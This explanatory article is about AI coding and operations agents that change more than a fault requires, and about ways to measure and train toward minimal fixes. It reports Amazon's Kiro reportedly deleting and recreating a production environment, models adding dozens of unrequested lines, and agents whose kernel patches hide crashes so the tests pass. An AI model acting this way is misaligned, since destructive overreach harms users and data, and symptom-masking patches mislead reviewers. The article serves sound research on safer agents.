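# Teaching AI agents to prefer small, local fixes over rebuilding

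## Agents that repair software, and the habit of changing too much

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions as well as to produce text. A coding agent reads a project's source code, runs commands, edits files, and continues based on the results until it has something to submit. An operations agent does similar work on running systems. It restarts services, changes settings, and creates or removes servers. Both types of agent often change more than the problem requires, which is called over-editing when the result still works. In the most drastic cases, an agent deletes something faulty and rebuilds it. The ideal is the smallest sufficient fix, meaning the smallest change, by a stated measure, that the problem's owner would judge to solve it.

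Agents now write a lot of software. Goldberg (2026) reports in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* that thousands of autonomous agents wrote every line of a new Amazon product, which imitates the company's cloud services on a developer's own computer. Repairing software is a different job from building a new product, because the existing code already does things that people and other programs rely on, and most of it is usually fine.

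### The Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer failed in one region of mainland China. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, use this service to track their spending. The Financial Times reported the failure in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire, which compared the newspaper's account with Amazon's, these people described a 13-hour interruption. They said that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to make changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is everything a piece of software needs to run, such as servers, settings and stored data. A production environment is one that real users depend on.

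Amazon disputed this in a post titled *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. It attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions), and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It called the event extremely limited, saying that it affected one service in one of its 39 regions, had no effect on computing, storage or databases, and led to no customer inquiries. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also said Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action", but the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected". AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

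Part of the dispute was over whether this was an isolated case. Several Amazon employees told the Financial Times that it was at least the second recent disruption involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the other event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) records that the company published another correction of the newspaper on 11 March. That month, Fortune (2026) described internal Amazon documents that had at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that the reference was gone before the meeting for which Amazon had prepared the document. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives both versions of the December outage and lists its exact date as unknown.

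The two versions conflict less than the tone of the exchange suggests. A misconfigured role explains how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to when it may have had other options. Amazon's statement neither denies the reported deletion nor describes the fault Kiro was working on, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether a smaller repair would have worked. The comparison with "any developer tool" is only partly right. An ordinary script deletes what somebody wrote it to delete, whereas an agent picks its own steps, and the person who grants it a broad role may have no particular deletion in mind. If the newspaper's sources are correct, tighter permissions would have prevented the outage, and a strong preference for repairing things in place might have prevented it too.

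### A one-line bug and a sixty-line patch

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted bugs in short, working Python functions. One was an off-by-one error, in which a boundary is one place too high or too low. Changing one line fixes it. GPT-5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI, fixed the bug but deleted five lines and inserted 60. Its version also validated the inputs, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve.

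Engineers call a set of changes like this, submitted together, a patch. They check patches partly by reading them and partly by running tests, short pieces of code that execute part of a program and compare the result with the expected one. A project's tests make up its test suite. The function in the experiment had five tests. The one-line patch and GPT-5.4's patch both pass all five, so the tests didn't require the additional code.

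The bug itself did not require a large patch either. Zhu and colleagues gave 20 leading models the same input five times each. Among the models that passed the tests on every attempt, the models' median patches ranged from 2 to 60 inserted lines, and the newest releases did not consistently write smaller patches than the models they replaced.

The extra lines make work first for the reviewer, who has to read 60 lines instead of one, find the line that fixed the bug, and work out whether any of the others changes something that matters. Input checks are often good practice, and Zhu and colleagues accept that such additions can be reasonable in open-ended programming. But the request here was to repair a function that was nearly correct, and in their interpretation, the model behaves as if it had been asked for robust code.

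In another example, a function logged a computer's processor use to a file, one record per line. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, repaired the planted bugs but also changed the output to a single block of data in a different layout. The tests passed, but another program that read the file line by line could well have stopped working.

It is unknown whether the same tendency produced both the 60-line patch and the reported deletion in China, but in both cases the agent replaced much of what it found when the fault may have been local. The consequences are very different. A patch normally sits in a repository, which stores a project's code and the history of changes to it, so colleagues can reject the patch or restore the older version later. A deletion in production takes effect at once, and the code's history cannot bring back lost data.

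### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

Researchers also usually score coding agents with tests. For about a year and a half, the standard measure was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), each task comes from one of twelve open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, and begins with an issue, a written report of a bug or a request for a change. The agent receives the issue's text and the repository as it was before a human developer resolved the issue. It must produce a patch without seeing the tests.

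The patch must then pass every test in two groups. The "FAIL_TO_PASS" tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the agent has solved the issue. The "PASS_TO_PASS" tests passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the agent has broken something unrelated. An agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks on which its patch passes all these tests.

The human fixes in this collection are mostly small. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, compared their length with estimates of how long an experienced engineer would need:

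| Estimated time for an engineer | Share of tasks | Average lines changed by the human fix |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |

Only three tasks had a longer estimate. These human patches make the benchmark convenient for studying oversized changes, since every task comes with an example of how small a fix the project's maintainers accepted. The resolve rate doesn't account for the size of a change, so an agent that changes five lines gets the same credit as one that changes 500 if the tests pass.

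The benchmark has other weaknesses, some of which bear directly on small fixes. By February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting results on it, the best score had reached 80.9 percent. OpenAI explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had audited 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In one task, the human patch fixed three separate issues in a mathematics library, but the task description covered only one. Models often made the described fix correctly but scored zero, because they had done only what was asked and so failed the tests for the other two issues.

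The audit also found that every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce the human patch, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. This complicates measuring the size of changes, because a model that has effectively memorised a five-line fix may simply reproduce it, which would reveal little about how much it changes in unfamiliar code.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30 percent of the new benchmark's tasks were also broken. Some had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. A patch that does too little can therefore pass the tests, as can one that does too much.

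### Why a pass does not reveal an oversized change

A test suite is a narrow oracle, the term for whatever decides that a result is acceptable. It runs the program on chosen inputs and compares outputs, so two patches that behave alike on those inputs get the same result, regardless of their length or how they behave on other inputs. Tests of existing behaviour catch damage only if somebody has written a test for it and somebody runs that test. SWE-bench Verified uses only the test files that the human developer touched. Brand and Denain mention work by Wang and colleagues, who found that some patches written by models caused failures when they ran a project's whole test suite.

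Operations has the same problem. A simple check of whether Cost Explorer responds would have failed during the outage and passed after either a 13-hour rebuild or a corrected setting.

Tests also matter because developers use them to train models. An agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action it could take in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, including any code and command output, and the action is the next piece of text. A model that over-edits has a policy that makes long rewrites likely even when a short repair would do.

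A reward is a number that scores what the agent did. In code repair, the simplest reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails. The one-line patch and GPT-5.4's version would both earn 1, so training on this reward would not favour the shorter patch.

Three training methods recur in research on smaller edits, and Zhu and colleagues tried all of them. Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on worked examples, which makes similar answers more likely. For the off-by-one bug, an example would be the broken function and its one-line fix. The researchers could generate these examples automatically because they had planted the bugs themselves.

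Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, raising the probability of the answer marked as better relative to the other. To build the pairs, the researchers had a model write eight repairs for each bug, threw away those that failed the tests, and marked the smallest remaining edit as better than the largest.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Zhu and colleagues sampled 16 repairs per bug. When a repair passed the tests, they reduced its reward in proportion to how far its edit exceeded the known minimal one.

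That deduction depends on knowing the minimal repair in advance. The researchers knew it because the bugs were planted. Nobody knows it for a fault that turns up in a large repository, let alone in a running service, where the number of changed lines may be a poor guide to what an action can destroy. An agent that is too averse to change could also leave a fault half repaired, or keep patching a system that its owners would rather rebuild. The practical problem is to specify a preference for the smallest sufficient fix when nobody knows that fix beforehand, train an agent to have that preference, and measure whether it does, without losing too much of the agent's useful work.

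## What counts as the smallest sufficient fix

A fix can be small in four ways. Edit size is the amount of text that changes, which researchers measure in lines or as edit distance. Edit distance here is the number of code tokens (the words and symbols of a program) inserted, deleted or substituted to turn one text into another. Necessity applies to each part of the fix, and a part is necessary if removing it would stop something required from working. Reach, which engineers also call blast radius, is the number of components, data stores and users that an action can affect. Reversibility is whether people can undo the action, how fast, and how completely.

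### How the measures come apart

One morning in January 2009, Google marked nearly every search result with the warning that the site "may harm your computer". An update to Google's list of web addresses known to install malicious software contained the entry "/", which matches every address. Computerworld's *Human error caused Google search bug* quotes the company's explanation that on-call engineers found the problem and restored the old file. The fault lasted 55 minutes by the times given in the Los Angeles Times' *Google mistakenly warns that search results ‘may harm your computer’* (2009). The edit was tiny and easy to reverse, but it affected almost everyone who used the search engine that morning.

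A patch can change many lines without changing what the program does. For example, renaming a function that a project calls in 500 places changes about 500 lines, but the program behaves exactly as before, provided that no outside program uses the old name.

Reversibility depends on circumstances as well as on the type of action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) reports controlled experiments with files, code repositories, databases and browsers. Recovery depended on what earlier state the system had captured and on what had changed since. The same deletion may therefore be easy to undo when there is a fresh backup and impossible to undo at another time.

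Actions also differ in how fully they can be undone. *POLAR* (2026) gives full credit to an agent's action if another action exactly reverses it, and less if the reversal loses something. Some actions keep their credit only while a condition holds, as with a booking the customer can cancel until Friday. Actions that use something up or have effects outside the system get no credit. Even a perfect restoration can leave effects behind. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) notes that restoring the previous definition of an agent's tool does not undo the calls the agent has already made with the changed one.

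Some systems combine reach and reversibility in a single score. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) calculates a "rollback confidence" for each repair that an agent proposes:

RC = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

B is the action's blast radius, Bmax is the largest blast radius among the candidate actions, and r runs from 0 (very hard to undo) to 1 (very easy). The researchers set r at 0.90 for rolling back a configuration and 0.10 for a restart, based on 30 recovery records they had labelled by hand. By default, an action that scores at least 0.6 goes ahead without human review.

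A restart with the widest reach scores 0.10, so a person has to review it. A restart with a tenth of that reach scores 0.91 and runs automatically. But a configuration rollback scores at least 0.90 whatever its reach, so it always runs without review. This seems too lenient, because a change that reaches every user can do a lot of harm before anyone reverses it.

### The shortest patch and the 1-minimal patch

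For code, researchers have defined the smallest fix formally. Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026), in *TRIM*, start from a patch P that an agent has written for a task T. Let len(P) be the number of lines that P adds or deletes, and let D(P, T) be the set of patches that can be made by removing changes from P and that still correctly satisfy T. The minimal patch P* is the shortest member of that set:

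P* = argmin len(Q), over all Q in D(P, T)

The excess in an agent's patch P is len(P) − len(P*), where P* is the smallest sufficient fix and len counts changed lines. In one example, an agent fixed a memory leak in Linux by changing 21 lines in five separate blocks. Only three of those lines were necessary, and they matched the human developer's fix, so the excess was 18 lines.

This definition covers only what can be cut from the agent's own patch. If an agent repairs an off-by-one error by rewriting the whole loop, and the new loop needs all 20 of its lines, then P* has 20 lines even though a one-character fix exists. Mathai and colleagues accept this restriction because the set of all patches that could solve a task is far too large to search.

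Even the restricted search can take a lot of computation, because a patch with n removable parts has 2ⁿ possible subsets. That is 32 subsets for five parts and more than a billion for 30.

A weaker property takes much less computation to check. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, called a set of changes 1-minimal if removing any single change loses the result of interest. Checking this takes one test run per change. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, apply the idea to patches by reverting each block of changed lines in turn, rerunning the task's tests, and counting the block as necessary if a test fails. The share of necessary blocks is the patch's necessity precision, which equals 1 exactly when the patch is 1-minimal.

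In their example, a function that reads dates should return an empty value when given empty text, but it raises an error instead. A hypothetical agent submits a patch with four blocks: a check on the input's type, the actual fix, a renamed variable, and a debugging message. Reverting the fix makes the test fail, but reverting any of the other three does not, so the patch scores 1/4.

The result depends on how finely one divides the patch. If a necessary line and an unnecessary one are in the same block, the whole block counts as necessary.

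### Delta debugging

Zeller and Hildebrandt also provided an algorithm, delta debugging, that shrinks a set of changes until it is 1-minimal. They developed it to simplify bug reports. In one case, printing a web page crashed the Mozilla browser, and the algorithm cut the page from 896 lines to a single line that still caused the crash. To shrink a patch, one replaces "still crashes" with "still passes the tests". The procedure is then:

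1. Split the changes into two halves and test each half alone. If one passes, throw the other away and start again with the half that passed.
2. If neither passes, split the changes into smaller parts. Test each part alone, then test everything except that part.
3. Whenever a smaller set passes, continue with that set. If none does, double the number of parts.
4. Stop when every part is a single change and removing any one of them makes the tests fail.

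An earlier version of the paper, Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, traces the search through eight changes, of which 1, 7 and 8 are together necessary to produce the failure. Neither half of the changes produces it, nor does any of the four pairs. The failure disappears when 1 and 2 are removed, but it still occurs without 3 and 4, and then without 5 and 6 as well. The algorithm tries the remaining four changes individually and drops 2. Three final tests confirm that 1, 7 and 8 must all stay.

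The search takes 19 different tests, compared with 256 possible subsets. In the worst case, n changes require n² + 3n tests. For 100 changes, that is 10,300 tests, whereas the number of possible subsets has 31 digits.

Testing subsets of a code change can be slow, and many subsets don't produce a program that runs. Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, searched 8,721 changes between two versions of a debugger for the one that caused a failure. This took 470 tests at about three minutes each. Grouping the changes by function reduced the number of tests to 97, because changes to the same function often depend on each other.

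A 1-minimal patch is not necessarily the shortest. Suppose an online shop ignores its customers' 10 percent discount codes, and an agent submits four edits, in this order:

1. The checkout page passes the discount code to the pricing function.
2. The pricing function returns cents instead of dollars.
3. The pricing function accepts the code and takes off 10 percent.
4. The checkout page divides the price by 100.

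Edits 1 and 3 fix the bug, while edits 2 and 4 cancel each other out. Removing only edit 2 makes the displayed price a hundred times too low, and removing only edit 4 makes it a hundred times too high. The four-edit patch is therefore 1-minimal, since no single edit can be removed without breaking it, even though edits 1 and 3 would be enough.

Delta debugging doesn't find the shorter patch here. It tests edits 1 and 2 together, then 3 and 4, then each edit alone, then each set of three, and all of these tests fail. If edits 1 and 3 had come first in the list, the first test would have found the shorter patch.

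Zeller and Hildebrandt define stricter versions of the property for such cases. A 2-minimal patch, for example, also has no pair of changes that can be removed. Checking every pair among 100 changes adds 4,950 tests. The 500-line renaming would still pass if the tests run all of those lines. Reverting any few of them leaves calls to a function that no longer exists, so each line looks necessary even when the repair never required the renaming.

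### What the fix has to be sufficient for

Shrinking a patch requires a way to check whether the shorter version is still good enough. This is usually a test suite, but one could also judge the fix against the issue as written, or against what the software's owner wants.

Researchers on automated repair call a patch "plausible" if it passes all the tests. A "correct" patch, in the words of *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017), "fixes and only fixes the bug". According to *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016), many early repair tools mostly accepted patches that gave wrong results on inputs outside the test suite. Some of these patches removed core functions of the program, which is often the shortest way to stop a crash.

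A more lenient oracle often makes the smallest fix smaller and never makes it larger, because each additional requirement can only rule patches out. Zeller observed this with random text that crashed a Unix formatting program. When any crash counted, the algorithm reduced a thousand characters to two or three, but the shorter text triggered a different bug. When the crash had to occur at the same point in the program, more than 50 characters remained.

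Trimming a patch to only what incomplete tests require can remove behaviour that somebody wanted. Goel and colleagues examined patches written by human developers and found that they could revert a third of the code blocks and still pass the task's tests. Reverting a block still changed what the program did in 84 percent of the cases they probed. Much of that behaviour was presumably intentional.

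Zeller's paper also describes a fix that stopped a symptom but left its cause. A widely used compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, crashed on a short piece of code. Switching on 31 optional settings stopped the crash, and delta debugging needed only seven tests to find a single setting that was enough. This tiny fix was 1-minimal, since the crash came back without it. But the setting can change the results of compiled programs, and the fault in the compiler was still there, so Zeller rejected the fix as a workaround.

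Coding agents produce similar fixes. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) tested several on crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. An agent using Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, stopped 74 percent of the crashes, but its patch was equivalent to the developer's for only about 20 percent of the bugs. A different patch can be valid, so the true success rate lies between those figures. Some of the agents' patches made the function return before it reached the check that crashed. Others replaced a bad value with a harmless one where the code should have reported an error.

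More feedback from a test that checks only for crashes did not make an agent's patches match the developer's more often. When an agent using Gemini 3 Pro could run its patched kernel to see whether it still crashed, the share of crashes it stopped rose from 58 to 75 percent, but the share of patches equivalent to the developer's stayed at 15 percent.

A short patch is not necessarily superficial. *SoK* (2026), a study of how kernel bugs get fixed, examined 6,946 repaired bugs and found that the median accepted fix changed five lines in one file. It also tested 13 automated repair methods, including agents based on 2026 models, on 80 crashes hard enough that the developers had to revise their own first fix. No method fixed more than five of them. When the proper fix spanned several files or functions, every method missed some of the places that needed changing. Most methods could not compile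 and run their patches in the experiment, which may have lowered their scores.

The written issue is an imperfect standard too. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes a task in an astronomy library where a model fixed how the software wrote a table but overlooked that the software also needed to read the table back in. The mathematics-library task in OpenAI's audit had the opposite problem, since its tests required more than the description did.

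The smallest sufficient fix has to be defined by the owner's judgement, even though an agent usually can't observe that judgement and has to rely on tests, the issue and the surrounding code. It helps to look for the cause before editing. One set of instructions in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) tells the agent to reproduce the failure, trace it back to the line where the program first goes wrong, and state the cause before changing anything. It forbids ignoring errors, forcing a wrong result into an acceptable range, and writing a special case for the failing example. It also asks for a fix that resolves the entire class of failures, which may require a longer patch than the issue seems to call for, because a shorter one would not be sufficient.

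### Four ways to repair a failed service

On a running system there may be no patch to shorten, but the same measures apply. In the following invented example, a service has failed and an agent has four options:

| Option | Chance of repair | Components touched | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wait | 0% | 0 | Nothing to undo |
| B. Correct one configuration value | 90% | 1 | One minute |
| C. Roll back the last release | 80% | 12 | Ten minutes |
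| D. Delete and recreate the environment | 97% | 40 | Hard to undo |

If the fault is in a single component, and each repair changes that component, the four measures rank the options as follows:

| Measure | Smallest first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the edit | A, B, C, D | No change, one value, everything the release changed, the whole environment |
| Necessity | B, C, D | B changes nothing superfluous, C changes 11 other components, and D changes 39; A has no parts to test |
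| Reach | A, B, C, D | 0, 1, 12 and 40 components |
| Reversibility | A, B, C, D | From nothing to undo to hard to undo |

Waiting does best on size, reach and reversibility, but it has no chance of repairing this fault, so it isn't sufficient. B is more likely to work than C and does better on every measure. D is the most likely to work, by seven percentage points over B, but it is the worst on all four measures. Its 97 percent also depends on how the oracle defines "repaired". If that only means that the service responds again, the figure includes rebuilds that lost customers' data.

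The rankings are less certain than they look in the table. C and D might each take a single command, so they would tie with B on size if size were measured by the number of commands. Necessity is hard to judge in advance because the agent may not know which component is at fault until a fix has worked.

Small changes to the story would also give a fix a wider reach or make it harder to undo, without changing the size of the edit. If all 40 components read the configuration value in B, correcting it would have the same reach as rebuilding the environment, as with Google's list of harmful sites. If the last release had changed how the service stores its data, rolling it back could make every order placed since then unreadable, and ten minutes would no longer be enough to undo the damage.

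## Why engineers keep changes small, and when they rebuild

For decades, engineers who run large services have chosen between small fixes and rebuilding. Many of their best-documented norms come from site reliability engineering (SRE), Google's name for running services with the methods of software engineering. Most of these norms favour changes that are small and quick to undo. Under a competing norm, immutable infrastructure, engineers never repair a server by hand but replace it.

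### Changes as a cause of outages

According to Google's *Introduction* to SRE, changes to a live system cause roughly 70 percent of outages. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* lists what triggered outages between 2010 and 2017, based on thousands of postmortems, the reports engineers write after an incident. New versions of programs triggered 37 percent of outages, new configurations 31 percent, and hardware only 2 percent.

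The proportion varies between companies. *Incidents*, an analysis of outages at another large company, attributes about a third of the outages' impact to changes. Neither figure gives the risk of a single change, because that also depends on how many changes went well.

Google limits the damage from changes by giving each service an error budget, the amount of downtime its availability target allows. A service that aims to be available 99.99 percent of the time can be down for about 4.3 minutes in a 30-day month. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* allows developers to release new features while some of the budget remains. Once it is used up, they stop making changes until the service has regained some of it or the month ends. The only exceptions are urgent security fixes and fixes for the cause of the errors. During a freeze, an agent could still submit a one-line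 repair of this kind, but not the cleanup that agents often add to it.

### Gradual rollout and quick rollback

Google's reliability engineers assume that any new release may contain bugs, so they first try it on a small part of the service, called the canary, and compare that part with the rest (Hilton, 2017). In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a new version fails 20 percent of the requests it handles. If it handles only 5 percent of traffic, 1 percent of all requests fail. With steady traffic, a service that aims for 99.99 percent of requests to succeed would use up its monthly error budget in about 22 minutes after a full release, but in a little over seven hours with the canary.

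The other 95 percent of the service also provides a comparison. Google warns against replacing the old system completely and comparing the service before and after, since something else may have changed in the meantime. An agent that deletes and rebuilds an environment has to rely on that weaker comparison. Canaries also have a drawback. SRE Weekly's *Issue #496* summarises Lorin Hochstein's argument that a slow rollout can make a problem harder to detect. In Google's example, the errors barely show in the overall figures, and engineers see them clearly only when they plot each version separately.

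When a release misbehaves, Google advises engineers to "roll back first and diagnose afterward". Suppose that a rollback takes ten minutes and works four times out of five, while finding the fault takes an hour. Rolling back first leads to an average outage of about 22 minutes, including the cases where the rollback fails and the outage lasts at least 70, while diagnosing first always leads to an outage of at least an hour. The rollback may reverse dozens of harmless changes along with the harmful one, so it is not the smallest edit. Engineers accept this because it returns the service to a state that worked recently. They can then trace the cause and make a smaller, lasting repair while the service is working.

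A rollback can also make things worse. In the summer of 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, installed new code on its servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, when trading opened on 1 August, a signal meant for the new code activated an old, unused function on that server, which sent out a flood of unwanted orders. Engineers responded by removing the new code from the other seven servers. The old code had been safe before, but the new signal activated the same function there, and those servers began sending unwanted orders too. The episode lasted about 45 minutes and cost Knight more than $460 million.

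Other outages have no faulty part to roll back or repair. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) introduces this problem with a day in 2019 when people mostly could not find places in Japan on Google Maps.

*Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) advises engineers to match the riskiness of a remedy to the severity of the outage. During a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016, engineers tried a risky way of shedding traffic, and it caused a cascading failure, in which one overloaded part brings down the next. The paper compares such remedies to the joke about moving house after finding a spider. It accepts, though, that engineers may decide to bypass normal procedures when everything is already broken.

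Rebuilding is risky partly because it involves many steps. Google considers adding new capacity riskier than moving traffic between existing machines, because it often requires changing configuration files and networks, then checking that the new capacity works. Recreating an environment involves much of the same work.

Engineers can keep changes small and still make them often. In March 2022, Google's engineers removed a single field from a payments database, and customers could no longer complete transactions. The engineers had already removed every use of the field from the code, but Google released new versions of one part of the system so slowly that the version still running needed the field. Walcer and colleagues conclude that long gaps between releases make it hard to work out whether a change is safe. Brush (2020), in *Move Fast to Unbreak Things*, argues that slowing down changes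 after an outage makes further breakage more likely.

### Small patches in code review

Google has similar norms for code. *Small CLs*, part of its code-review guide, says 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a changelist (CL, Google's term for a patch) and 1,000 is usually too large. A 200-line patch may be fine in one file but is usually too large if spread over 50. Reviewers can reject a patch for its size alone.

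The guide also tells developers to put refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does, in a separate patch from a bug fix. A small cleanup, such as renaming a local variable, can go in with the fix. The 60 lines that GPT-5.4 inserted to correct an off-by-one error fall short of this standard because they mix the fix with other changes, not because they are too many for one patch.

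Some patches cannot be small. For example, changing the type of value a widely used function accepts may require edits to dozens of files. Such a patch can still be limited to one purpose, according to a testing note from Google.

*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski et al., 2018) examined nine million reviewed changes at Google. The median change was 24 lines long, and about 90 percent of changes touched fewer than ten files. The median wait for a first response was less than an hour for small changes and about five hours for very large ones. The study does not show that size alone caused the longer wait, because large changes may also be more complicated.

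### Change size and defects

Nagappan and Ball (2005), in *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density*, measured how much each of 2,465 compiled components changed between Windows Server 2003 and its first service pack, a later collection of updates. They then tried to predict each component's defect density, the number of defects relative to its size. The raw number of changed lines predicted it poorly. Measures that related the changes to the component's size, or to the time over which developers made them, worked much better and distinguished fault-prone components from the rest with 89 percent accuracy. Changing 200 lines of a 400-line component may therefore be a stronger sign of defects than changing 200 lines of a 20,000-line component.

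Kamei and colleagues (2013), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, studied individual changes in six open-source and five commercial projects. They traced bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the faulty lines, then built a statistical model to predict which changes would introduce a defect. The model used 14 measures, including the size of the change, the number of files it touched and the developer's experience. It classified changes with 68 percent accuracy and identified 64 percent of those that introduced a defect. Changes that touched more files were more likely to introduce a defect, as were changes meant to fix an earlier one.

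Both studies found only correlations. Badly designed code tends to need large changes and to have many defects, so bad design could cause both.

Larger changes would also contain more defects even if their individual lines were no riskier. Suppose every changed line has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of introducing a defect. A five-line patch then has a 0.5 percent chance of introducing at least one, and a 500-line patch has a 39 percent chance. Splitting the 500 lines into 100 small patches makes a defect easier to find and undo, but the total risk is still 39 percent. If 495 of those lines are unnecessary, leaving them out reduces the risk to 0.5 percent. Most advice to engineers is about splitting work that somebody wants done, but an agent that over-edits can often leave the extra work out.

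### Small batches and AI-assisted work

AI has made the number of changes a problem as well as their size. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify responded to the increase by changing its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity. If the risk per change stays the same, twice as many changes will cause about twice as many failures.

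DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme at Google Cloud, recommends making every change as small as possible, partly because small changes are easier to recover from. DORA's guide *Working in small batches* treats code that takes more than a week to complete and check as too big a batch. The guide warns that AI tools make this limit harder to keep, because developers often use them to generate large, complete features.

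DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals. People who used and trusted AI more reported faster software delivery, but also more instability, meaning more releases needed urgent repairs or led to unplanned work. In the previous year's survey, more AI use was associated with slower delivery and more instability. The researchers also checked whether AI helps teams fix problems so quickly that instability matters less, and found no evidence that it does.

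In DORA's 2025 survey, the association between AI use and product performance was stronger among people who worked in small batches. Google Cloud reports that AI-assisted teams performed better when they often used rollback features. DORA describes the survey findings as comparisons between people, since a survey of this kind cannot establish cause. In its guide, DORA calls small batches a "critical countermeasure" to the instability that comes with AI, but the benefits it reports are for product performance and friction at work, so the evidence that small batches reduce instability is indirect.

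Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports no evidence that teams with strong engineering before AI avoided the decline in quality that came with heavy AI use. The company, which sells software for measuring engineering work, analysed two years of activity data from more than 4,000 teams. Its finding concerns engineering performance in general, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from small batches.

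The situation may also be improving. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), from the software-testing company CircleCI's newsletter Confident Commit, reports that developers were struggling with oversized changes and broken builds at the start of 2026. By August, the success rate of automated checks on teams' main code had recovered from a five-year low, perhaps partly because teams were running more checks.

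### The case for replacing servers

Small fixes made by hand can gradually make identical servers different, which engineers call configuration drift. Suppose a company has 20 identical servers. One runs out of memory, so an engineer raises a limit on that machine by hand. A month later, a colleague changes a different setting on three others. After ten such edits, each made on some servers but not others, there are 1,024 possible combinations of settings. A test on one server no longer shows how the next will behave, and a new server lacks every fix that nobody wrote down. *SnowflakeServer* (Fowler, 2012) describes the end result, a machine with so many manual changes that nobody can reproduce it. Knight's missed server shows how much damage one difference between supposedly identical machines can do.

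Immutable infrastructure prevents drift by forbidding repairs to running machines. In *ImmutableServer*, Morris (2013) defines an immutable server as one that engineers replace instead of modifying once it is in use. A program builds each server from a written definition of everything the server needs. To raise the memory limit, an engineer changes one line of the definition, builds and tests a new server, and replaces the old one. All 20 servers eventually get the same change, and the definition's history records who made it. The edit is as small as the manual repair, even though the engineer replaces the whole server.

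Some tools keep servers consistent by repeatedly resetting their settings to match a definition, but they correct only the settings that the definition covers. Replacing a server also removes leftovers that nobody knows about. This matters most after a break-in, because an investigator who deletes three malicious files cannot be sure that there was no fourth. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012) lists rebuilding systems from scratch as one way to recover. A full rebuild may then be the smallest sufficient fix, because nobody can show that a smaller one would work.

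Replacing servers often is also good practice for emergencies. Walcer and colleagues recommend testing recovery methods before an outage, and a company that replaces its servers every week tests one of those methods each time.

### When replacement is the smaller intervention

Replacing a server can be safer than patching it if four conditions hold:

| Condition | Why it matters | What to check first |
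|---|---|---|
| The data is stored elsewhere | Deleting the server loses nobody's records | Which disks and databases would disappear with it |
| The definition is complete | The new server has everything the old one needed | Whether a server built from it passes the tests |
| Traffic moves before the deletion | Users always have a working server | Whether the new server handles real requests correctly |
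| The old copy stays for a while | Engineers can switch back and examine the fault | Whether it still works and has current data |

If one of 20 servers is faulty and each handles 5 percent of the traffic, an engineer can build a replacement and send it 1 percent. If the new server fails, the engineer sends that traffic back. If it works, it takes over the faulty server's whole share, and the old machine stays available for a day. At worst, the replacement affects 5 percent of requests, the same as a bad manual patch on one server. The replacement is also easier to undo than a patch, because the engineer can switch the traffic back without having to remember what they typed.

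Deleting first removes these advantages. If someone added an access rule to the old server by hand, engineers may notice that the definition lacks it only after they have deleted the only record of the rule. The 13-hour interruption reported in the Kiro incident suggests that no working copy had taken over before the deletion.

Keeping the old copy is less useful when the data keeps changing. Suppose an online shop switches to a new environment with its own database and takes 300 orders before a fault appears. Switching back restores the service, but the old database won't have those orders unless somebody copies them across. If the two environments shared a database, the orders would not be missing.

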